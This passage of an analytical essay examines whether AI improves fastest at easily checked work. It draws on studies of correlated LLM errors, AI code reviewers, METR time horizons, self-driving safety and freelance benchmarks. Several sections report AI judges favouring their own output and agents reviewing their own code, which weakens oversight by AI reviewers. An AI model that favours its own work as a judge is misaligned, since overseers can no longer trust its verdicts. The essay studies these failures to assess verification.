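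Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

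Bigger panels don't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. If the average correlation between *k* judges is φ, the panel is worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. By the same measure, human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. Some of the sentences are ambiguous, though, so models that were "wrong" together may have shared a reasonable minority reading.

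Similar results come from more practical fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote didn't always select the correct answer. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

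In all these experiments, the models gave a judgement or an answer. A code reviewer can also run the program, and a crash is evidence that doesn't depend on what the model learned in training. Running the code should therefore reduce shared errors, but the reviewers in Yang and colleagues' study spent most of their effort reading, and the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its steps.

### Judges that favour their own output

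An AI reviewer may also favor work like its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how AI judges ranked answers to medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges ranked it. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so the judges seem to favor a familiar kind of answer even when its author is hidden.

A judge might prefer its own work simply because it is better, so it matters to compare different judges' rankings of the same answer. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also discusses this problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but hardly any in weaker Claude models, and one small Llama model underrated its own work.

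Kim and colleagues show how shared errors can have the same effect. A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. It therefore overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company. It also underrates stronger models, because it rejects right answers to questions it gets wrong.

Many projects skip the simple precaution of having a reviewer other than the agent that wrote the code. Zhong and colleagues found 928 review conversations in which an AI agent commented on agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own work.

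### Will checking become as cheap as producing?

One reason for optimism is that AI reviewers are built from the same models as the agents they check, so both should get cheaper and better together. A review already costs between a few cents and a few dollars. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a much smaller model caught 78% as many bugs as the best one at 21% of the cost. If reviewers and agents keep improving together, the human time needed per output could fall about as fast as the cost of producing it.

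The objection is that reviews can get cheaper without reliable checks getting cheaper. When a reviewer misses an error, its verdict looks like a correct pass, so nobody can tell from its records alone how often this happens. A company could have a second model check the first, but would then have to find out how much the second one misses, and the same problem arises with each reviewer it adds. Somebody eventually has to compare verdicts with something other than a model's opinion, such as a test, a real-world result or an expert's judgement.

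Kohli cites a proof that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human-labelled cases needed by more than half.

### Ways to stop the regress

The best reply is that people can check the reviewer without checking all its work. Suppose the independent reviewer in the first example handles 10,000 outputs. It flags 2,400, and people find that 1,600 of those are wrong. They also check a random 300 of the 7,600 that passed and find 16 errors. This suggests about 405 errors among all the passed outputs, so the reviewer caught roughly 1,600 of 2,005, or 80%. If the reviewer shared the agent's blind spots, people would find about 37 errors in the same sample instead of 16, a difference they would notice.

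The audit covers only 3% of the outputs. As with the prescribing pilots, the sample hardly needs to grow with the volume of work, but people have to repeat the audit when either the reviewer or the model it checks changes. Yang and colleagues found that some upgraded reviewers missed bugs that the older version had caught, even though they were better overall. Kim and colleagues recommend calibrating each pair of judge and model separately.

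Some checks need no human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. The method can't detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

Choosing varied reviewers also helps, but the results on model families suggest that using another company's model doesn't add enough variety. Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were better than AI at catching code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. A person, a test suite or a proof checker may therefore add more to an AI reviewer than a second model would.

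Pipelines can send cases to people when reviewers disagree or when a model's confidence is low. Trust-or-Escalate, an approach Kohli describes, uses one model's confidence to decide when a person should check and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Disagreement is a weaker signal. In the table of correlated reviewers, it exposes only about half of the first reviewer's misses when the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. It ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% of the time on new kinds, compared with 50% for guessing.

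Finally, agents can produce work that is easier to check. Yang and colleagues found that reviewers missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file, and were much better at finding bugs visible in the changed lines. Splitting a big change into smaller ones that each have a single purpose should therefore help both human and AI reviewers, although it can hide errors in how the pieces fit together.

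A strategy memo can be split up too. An AI reviewer could check each market figure against its source, and a person could audit a sample of those checks in an afternoon. This would reveal little about whether the company should follow the advice, and auditing that part would require the same two-year wait as judging the memo itself.

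## Domains that do not fit the pattern

Translation, image generation and chatbots all improved very quickly, although no automatic checker could tell a good result from a bad one. Using ordinary computer programs and trading shares both have a fairly clear measure of success, but training AI to do them has been harder. Both kinds of case are compatible with the premise that easy checks improve training, since checks can help without being necessary or sufficient. But the exceptions raise the possibility that code and mathematics lead for some other reason.

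### Skills learned from examples

A sentence usually has many good translations, so a program can't mark one right or wrong against an answer key. BLEU, long the standard automatic score, counts the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one, so a good translation can score low because it uses different words. Developers still made rapid progress because they had so many human translations to train their systems on. In 2017, Google researchers trained the first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, on about 36 million pairs of English and French sentences. Governments and international bodies had produced much of this kind of material for their own use.

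A model can learn far more per token from imitating examples than from a pass-or-fail mark, as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* also points out. A developer with millions of good examples can therefore make a lot of progress without a checker, and may need one only to exceed the quality of those examples.

Image generators also learned from examples. The developer adds random noise to a picture and trains a network to predict that noise, using the picture's caption as a guide. A program can score the prediction exactly because the developer knows what noise it added, even though nobody has defined what makes a picture good. One public collection, LAION-5B, links to more than five billion captioned images.

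Developers trained chatbots partly on people's preferences. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on example answers to about 13,000 prompts and on contractors' rankings of answers to about 33,000 more. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a kind of inexact checker that depended on human opinion. The method worked with so few ratings because the model had already learned to write from a vast amount of text.

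Image generation and translation differ in how easily users can check the results. Someone who asks for a picture of a lighthouse can see at once whether it will do, so image generation fits the premise that people delegate what they can easily check, even though it is an exception to the premise about training. A traveller who can't read Japanese can't check a translated menu, but uses it because ordering the wrong dish does little harm. The same person would probably pay a translator for a contract.

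### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so there is no cheap way to test a new prediction. But biologists had spent decades adding structures to the public Protein Data Bank, which held about 170,000 of them by 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins. A program could compare AlphaFold's predictions with these structures with very little computation.

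Having a large set of known answers differs from having an easy way to check each new one. Known answers let a developer train a model and measure how often it is right on examples it hasn't seen. With an easy check, the model can keep practising where nobody knows the answer, as AlphaGo Zero did without any human games. AlphaFold had no such check and learned from known answers.

The known answers also helped people decide when to trust AlphaFold. It gives a confidence score for each part of a structure, and biologists can compare those scores with its errors on proteins whose structures they have already solved. They can then use a new prediction without confirming it in the laboratory. The comparison provides weaker evidence for unusual proteins, because the data bank mostly contains proteins that biologists could study successfully.

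### Computer use and grindability

In AI, "computer use" means operating ordinary software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Success is often easy to confirm, for example by checking whether an item has been ordered. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that progress has nevertheless been slower than in code and mathematics because a domain has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. He means that a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time and can be reset to the same point.

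In coding, a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a project, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. A thousand three-minute attempts take three minutes in parallel. Done one after another on a single account, they take 50 hours and may leave a thousand orders to cancel. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications to practise on, but Patel says this takes a lot of labour.

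Grindability resembles Karpathy's requirements that an environment be resettable and efficient. Patel's example separates these two requirements from the score itself, but it doesn't fully isolate them from other factors. He also mentions that models see less high-quality visual material in early training, and that an hour of video takes up about a million tokens.

The slow progress in computer use may also be temporary. In an earlier interview, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel that computer use was a little behind expectations but on track to be solved. Patel expects rapid progress once agents can write accurate copies of applications for other agents to practise on.

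Benchmark scores for computer use had risen quickly before Patel wrote his essay in June 2026. When researchers introduced OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop software, in 2024, people completed about 72% of the tasks and the best model about 12%. In September 2025, Anthropic reported 61.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This rise is better evidence of a short delay in computer use than of a lasting barrier. But OSWorld runs on virtual computers that reset after every attempt, so it mostly measures the kind of computer use that developers can already train models on, and models could do worse on live websites.

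Patel thinks simulators will be much less help with starting a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered.

### Trading

Profit is an exact score that arrives automatically, but luck has a large effect on it. Suppose a strategy beats the market by 5% a year on average, and its yearly results vary around that average with a standard deviation of 15%. The number of years it typically takes to distinguish the strategy from luck, with 95% confidence, is

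(1.96 × 15 / 5)² ≈ 35

Fast trading is much easier to check. If a strategy gains 0.01% per trade on average with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the same formula gives about 9,600 trades. A program that makes 1,000 independent trades a day would reach that number in ten days. How well trading fits the pattern therefore depends on how often the trader gets a result.

Practising on old prices doesn't solve the problem. If a developer tests 1,000 worthless strategies on the same past data, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, about 25 will pass. Reinforcement learning searches through far more possibilities than that, so it can find strategies that score well only by coincidence. Past data also can't show how other traders would have reacted to the program's own orders, which is probably why Patel includes profitable day trading among the skills that a model can't rehearse in a data centre.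 And if a strategy works, competitors may copy it until it stops working.

### Self-driving cars

One safe trip is almost no evidence that a driverless car is safe. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, even an average driver has about a 1 in 26,500 chance of an injury crash on a ten-mile trip.

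*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how many miles self-driving cars must be tested for, using the same reasoning as the 3/*n* rule for prescriptions. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Injuries are more common, so a few million miles can be enough to assess them.

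Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015, too few for a useful comparison of injuries. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
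| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. A single death would raise it to about 435 million. Waymo's table counts deaths and serious injuries together, and its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

The size of the reduction depends partly on the human benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also varies from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, which is the main reason Waymo's reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety provides some outside support. It found 1.28 crashes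 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

A large reduction in crashes can hide a specific weakness. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, California. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes a video of a Waymo trying to pass police who were slowing traffic on another freeway. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways by adding a restriction to the company's permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every market.

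Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing, so these incidents would not have changed the crash statistics. Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, so the 82% reduction is not evidence about freeway driving. The regulator instead looked at one kind of mistake and whether Waymo had fixed it. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that similar incidents had led to a restriction and a nationwide pause in May, and that Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July. The department said the cars kept entering construction zones despite the company's corrective actions. Waymo now has to show that its cars can detect and respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

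The MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so its past safety record may not apply to the cars now on the road. This problem is more serious for fatal crashes than for injury crashes. If a new version caused injury crashes as often as human drivers do, it would have only about a 2% chance of completing a million miles without one, so Waymo would soon notice. Noticing a similar change in the risk of death could take hundreds of millions of miles.

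Self-driving is a partial exception. Checking the software was slow and expensive, which probably delayed delegation for years but didn't prevent it. In November, passengers took more than half a million Waymo rides a week on city streets. None of them could check the software themselves, but they can delegate the driving because the company and its regulators collect the evidence once for everybody.

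### Other reasons code and mathematics might lead

Software has at least four advantages besides its tests, and each could explain some of its lead. The public internet contains an enormous amount of code, businesses pay well for coding tools, AI developers are programmers who can recognise good work, and laboratories choose to train heavily on code.

In an interview published in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), Karpathy gives more weight to the laboratories' choices than he did in *Verifiability*. He attributes uneven ability to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". His example is chess, which the models played much better in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. Karpathy attributes this to a large amount of chess data added to the training material. Chess was equally easy to check before and after, so if he is right, checkability can't explain the improvement.

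An AI-written summary that Karpathy published with the interview roughly describes a spike in ability as verifiability times training attention times data coverage times economic value. Multiplying these factors is probably wrong. It implies that a domain with almost no verifiability can't have a spike, but translation improved quickly because it had so much data. One factor seems able to make up for another, at least until ability reaches the level of the human examples.

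| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over cheap checking |
|---|---|
| Training data | Domains with good checkers but few written examples improve slowly |
| Revenue | Among equally checkable domains, AI improves fastest where customers pay most |
| Developers' expertise | AI improves faster at the kinds of software its developers use than at other software with equally good tests |
| Laboratories' choices | A checkable domain stays behind until a laboratory trains on it, then improves suddenly |

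AI improved very quickly at formal proofs in Lean, even though people had written relatively few problems in Lean and hardly anyone was paying for proofs. This is evidence that data and revenue don't fully explain which domains advance fastest. However, it's unclear how much of the progress came from proofs being easy to check, because Google DeepMind also chose to put great effort into AlphaProof, and its developers understood mathematics well.

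Comparisons within software are more useful because the data, revenue and expertise are largely the same. Karpathy complains that agents' code works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle. He repeatedly tried to get models to simplify microGPT, his very short program for training a language model, and they couldn't. He suspects that training rewards elegant code poorly or not at all. If so, models are better at writing working code than elegant code because of what developers can score or choose to score, not because data or customers are lacking. But METR's maintainers had fewer complaints about code quality with a newer Claude model, so this gap can shrink even without an exact test.

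The explanations also overlap. A laboratory may concentrate on code because code is easy to check, then use revenue from the resulting product to pay for more training. A study that compared only domains with equal investment would miss this indirect effect and underestimate the importance of easy checking.

A controlled experiment could measure the direct effect of better verification on capability. A developer could choose several domains that models have had little training in and give each the same number of tasks and the same computing power. Some tasks would be randomly assigned a good checker and others a weakened one, such as a test suite with half its tests removed. If better checkers led to much larger gains from the same starting ability, data and revenue couldn't explain the difference. The experiments that trained Qwen models on random scores were a small version of this test,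 and their results varied greatly between model families.

Karpathy says the leading laboratories haven't included some valuable, checkable domains in their training, though he declined to name any. He advises start-ups to build practice environments for such domains and train models on them. If a start-up made large gains there with little data, that would show that a good checker can work without a large laboratory's attention.

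## Whether judgment-heavy work is falling behind

Few researchers dispute that AI is currently better at work that a program can check than at work that needs expert judgment. They disagree about whether its performance on judgment-heavy work will improve just as fast but later, improve more slowly, or stop improving at a lower level.

### Three predictions on a graph

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though it usually finishes them much sooner than the expert would.

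Suppose the 50% horizon is 40 hours for checkable work and 4 hours for judgment-heavy work, and the horizon for checkable work doubles every 3.6 months. The doubling time comes from METR's latest results, and the other numbers are invented.

| Horizon in hours | Now | After 7.2 months | After 14.4 months | After 21.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 40 | 160 | 640 | 2,560 |
| Judgment-heavy work, constant delay | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
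| Judgment-heavy work, widening gap | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Judgment-heavy work, lower ceiling | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

With a constant delay, judgment-heavy work reaches every level about 12 months after checkable work does. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling has the same height, the two lines are parallel. On an ordinary graph, judgment-heavy work appears to be falling behind because the difference in hours grows from 36 to 2,304.

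If the gap widens, the lines spread apart even on a logarithmic scale, and in this example the delay grows from 12 months to almost 23. If judgment-heavy work has a lower ceiling, its line flattens. But the two cases look exactly the same for the first seven months, so distinguishing them requires a longer record.

Graphs of percentage scores can mislead in the opposite direction. Once models score 100% on checkable tasks, their scores on judgment-heavy tasks can only catch up, even if their ability at checkable work is still growing.

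### Computer-checked mathematics

Mathematics shows how fast AI can advance in checkable work. In 2024, AlphaProof took up to three days to solve some problems from a contest for school students. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3SAT puzzles grows exponentially with their size. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the result came with a proof in Lean, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

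In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted it. But Douglas, Gross and colleagues said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof didn't properly credit the earlier human work it relied on, something a proof checker can't test for.

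### METR's time horizons

To calculate a horizon, METR times skilled professionals on most of its tasks. It runs each AI agent six times per task, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50%. The horizon averages over very different tasks. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third every time, another third never and the rest sometimes.

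METR's original results, from March 2025, showed the best models' horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new tasks also changed the estimated horizons of individual models, lowering that of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raising that of GPT-5 by 55%. So the choice of tasks affects how fast progress looks, even when a program scores all of them.

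By May 2026, the best models had become too capable for this set of tasks, and METR warned that measurements of time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

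The human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The previous set had the same weakness, as METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a consistent error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short. The pace of improvement is therefore more certain than the claim about a working week.

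A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks AI can do is rising steadily. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If judgment-heavy work has a similar easy stretch, its horizon could grow quickly for a while and then more slowly, even if the underlying rate of progress stayed the same.

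METR has some evidence for a constant delay. It found similar exponential trends in other domains, though with very different horizons. But agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

### Designing evaluations and rating arguments

The November update includes a few tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. But it also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, and models from a year ago "clearly below the bar".

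These statements seem to conflict, and Faisal's article adds to the confusion by stating that no model cleared the bar. Most likely, METR's grade describes the quality of a design, while "useful" means that METR would use it in its research, so a design can pass without being useful. "Borderline" also suggests that the staff weren't sure the work was good enough. The lack of a usable design matters more for deciding whether to delegate, while the change in grade matters more for working out the trend.

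In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), which contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, AI safety, politics and other subjects. Human experts rated, among other things, whether each critique attacks a central part of the position, how well the attack succeeds and whether its claims are correct. METR (2026) had already used this dataset in September to test Opus 5.5 before its release.

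An AI reviewer needs the same skill, because it has to tell serious objections from trivial ones. If models are still worse than people at this, AI reviewers of strategy memos are likely to be weaker than AI reviewers of code. However, the test treats the experts' ratings as the right answers, so a model loses marks whenever it disagrees with them, even if its disagreement is reasonable.

Models' grade in evaluation design rose from "clearly below" to "borderline" in a year, which is evidence that they hadn't already hit a ceiling there. But two grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, so they can't show whether the gap is constant or widening. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that judgment-heavy tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

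### OpenAI's records of its own research

OpenAI has published data on how well coding agents do the work its researchers give them. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

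A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where the agents' performance remains uneven. The first two rows below show the main figures for tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as given in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The other rows are rough calculations, made by placing each success rate at the middle of its time band and drawing the kind of curve METR uses through the two points.

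| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's rate, it would have grown nearly fourfold. The 80% horizon barely changed. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, especially at 80%, which is far above either success rate. Still, agents seem to have become much more likely to finish a long task without becoming much more dependable on short ones.

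OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the tasks in March were easy ones with a 40% success rate and half were hard ones with a 6% success rate, making the overall rate 23%. If researchers then gave agents only the easy tasks, the overall rate would rise to 40% without any improvement in the agents.

The opposite is just as plausible, because people tend to give harder work to agents they trust. Suppose the agents' success rates improved to 70% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rose from 50% to 60%. The overall success rate would be 46%, but with the original mix it would have been 50%. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve the problem, since two tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

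From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). This doesn't fit well with the argument that AI advances fastest where work is easy to check, because programmers can test such code for both correctness and speed. Differences in task length may explain the gap. Monitoring may also be easy most of the time, because an agent watching a healthy run only has to avoid raising a false alarm.

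### Naam's comparison with real work

The writer and investor Ramez Naam thinks this kind of data undermines the best-known forecasts of AI progress. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. According to Faisal, the internal horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, and the gap had roughly tripled since June.

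Naam blames how researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a program can grade as pass or fail, so they leave out much of what makes real work messy. On this reading, the gap between benchmarks and real work is already large and still widening.

Naam's article lists three objections from critics. One is that the comparison relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Naam's benchmark figures are ECI scores converted into METR horizons, so a conversion error would change the ratios. METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's tasks are meant for someone new to a project, and METR thinks it probably overestimates how long an expert would need. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, the same job could count as four hours for METR and one hour for OpenAI.

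Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in the comparison, but outsiders can't test this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible. Newsroom America reports that the study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

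The third objection is that some of the tasks may be impossible. For example, a researcher might ask an agent to fix a fault in a system the agent can't access. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent only just reaches 80%, so its 80% horizon reflects almost nothing about its ability. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) likewise points out that if 2% of its own tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

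Impossible tasks could also explain why the 80% horizon barely grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Naam is probably right that benchmarks exaggerate what agents can do in real workplaces, but a factor of 33 or 41 depends heavily on choosing 80%. The comparison is also only partly about judgement. Much of the work inside OpenAI is code with tests, and an agent can fail at it because the instructions were vague or the project was unfamiliar.

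### Rapid gains on work that people judge

Scores on one important test of judgment-heavy work have risen very fast, which would be surprising if such work were falling steadily further behind. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

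Odds are easier to compare with the coding data than percentage points, because a ten-point gain is a larger improvement near zero than near 50%. The odds of success on freelance projects rose about 27-fold in roughly a year. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, they rose 2.9-fold in seven months, or about sixfold at an annual pace. By this measure, AI improved faster on work that people judge than on work that is largely code.

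However, the freelance projects are not the hardest kind of judgment-heavy work. Each one comes with a brief, and the judges can compare the result with a professional's finished version, whereas no such version exists for a strategy memo.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests something closer to scientific judgement. It gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so coding skill couldn't explain the differences between models. Each model was compared with the best attempt at each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt. Models' efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

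That is similar to the pace of METR's time horizons, but the units differ. Doubling efficiency means reaching the same result with half the computing power, while doubling a time horizon means completing tasks that are twice as long.

So Opus 5.5 was better than the experts at choosing experiments, but only borderline at designing evaluations. A likely explanation is that the model can use the result of each experiment to choose the next, whereas it gets no feedback on an evaluation design until METR's staff decide whether they want it. If so, the important difference is within judgment-heavy work, between judgments that can soon be corrected by results and judgments that only other people can assess. This would fit the argument about easy verification well, although two tests of one model can't establish it.

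### Why progress is easier to see where checking is cheap

It is hard to measure whether judgment-heavy work is falling behind because people have to grade the results, which also makes it hard to train AI on such work. METR can run an agent about 1,000 times on its automatically scored tasks and learn within weeks how often the agent succeeds, but METR's researchers have to read every design in a set of evaluation designs to grade them.

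Suppose they read 12 designs from a model and find none useful. The true rate of useful designs could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. If a new model raised the true rate from 2% to 10%, they would still have a 28% chance of finding none in the next 12. They could easily miss an improvement of that size, which would be obvious on the automatic tasks.

Reviewers' standards can also change. Staff who read their first AI-designed evaluation in 2025 may expect more from one in 2026, which would make a real improvement look smaller. A simple check is to mix older models' work in with the new and hide which model produced each piece. If reviewers now give the old work lower marks than they did at the time, their standards have risen.

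The choice of tasks can also hide a gap. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out in April 2026 that METR's tasks, like those of most AI benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while tasks in real workplaces often connect to other tasks and involve other people. METR acknowledges in its note on time horizons that most human work lasting months requires collaboration, which its tasks leave out. A benchmark could therefore show a horizon of several months before any model could do several months of an ordinary job.

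Both a lack of measured progress and fast progress on benchmarks are therefore weak evidence about how quickly AI is improving at judgment-heavy work. The Remote Labor Index and TasteVal, which have the most encouraging results, both have something reliable to compare the model's work with. Researchers have the least data on work that offers no such comparison, where any gap in progress would probably be largest.

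### Competing forecasts

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, has suggested that AI may plateau at a lower level on work that is hard to check. The argument is that models need reliable scores to get far beyond the human examples they imitate. Anthropic, by contrast, has described capability curves that rise fairly uniformly across different kinds of task. That would suggest that hard-to-check work lags by a constant delay or not at all.

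The Remote Labor Index can't yet settle this disagreement. A model that had levelled off at the standard of a good professional could still match the professional on most projects, so a score of 41.3% could mean that models are still below such a plateau. TasteVal is more relevant because Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than the best of the recruited experts, which is evidence against a human-level ceiling on that skill. However, those experiments gave the model feedback that is never available for many kinds of judgement.

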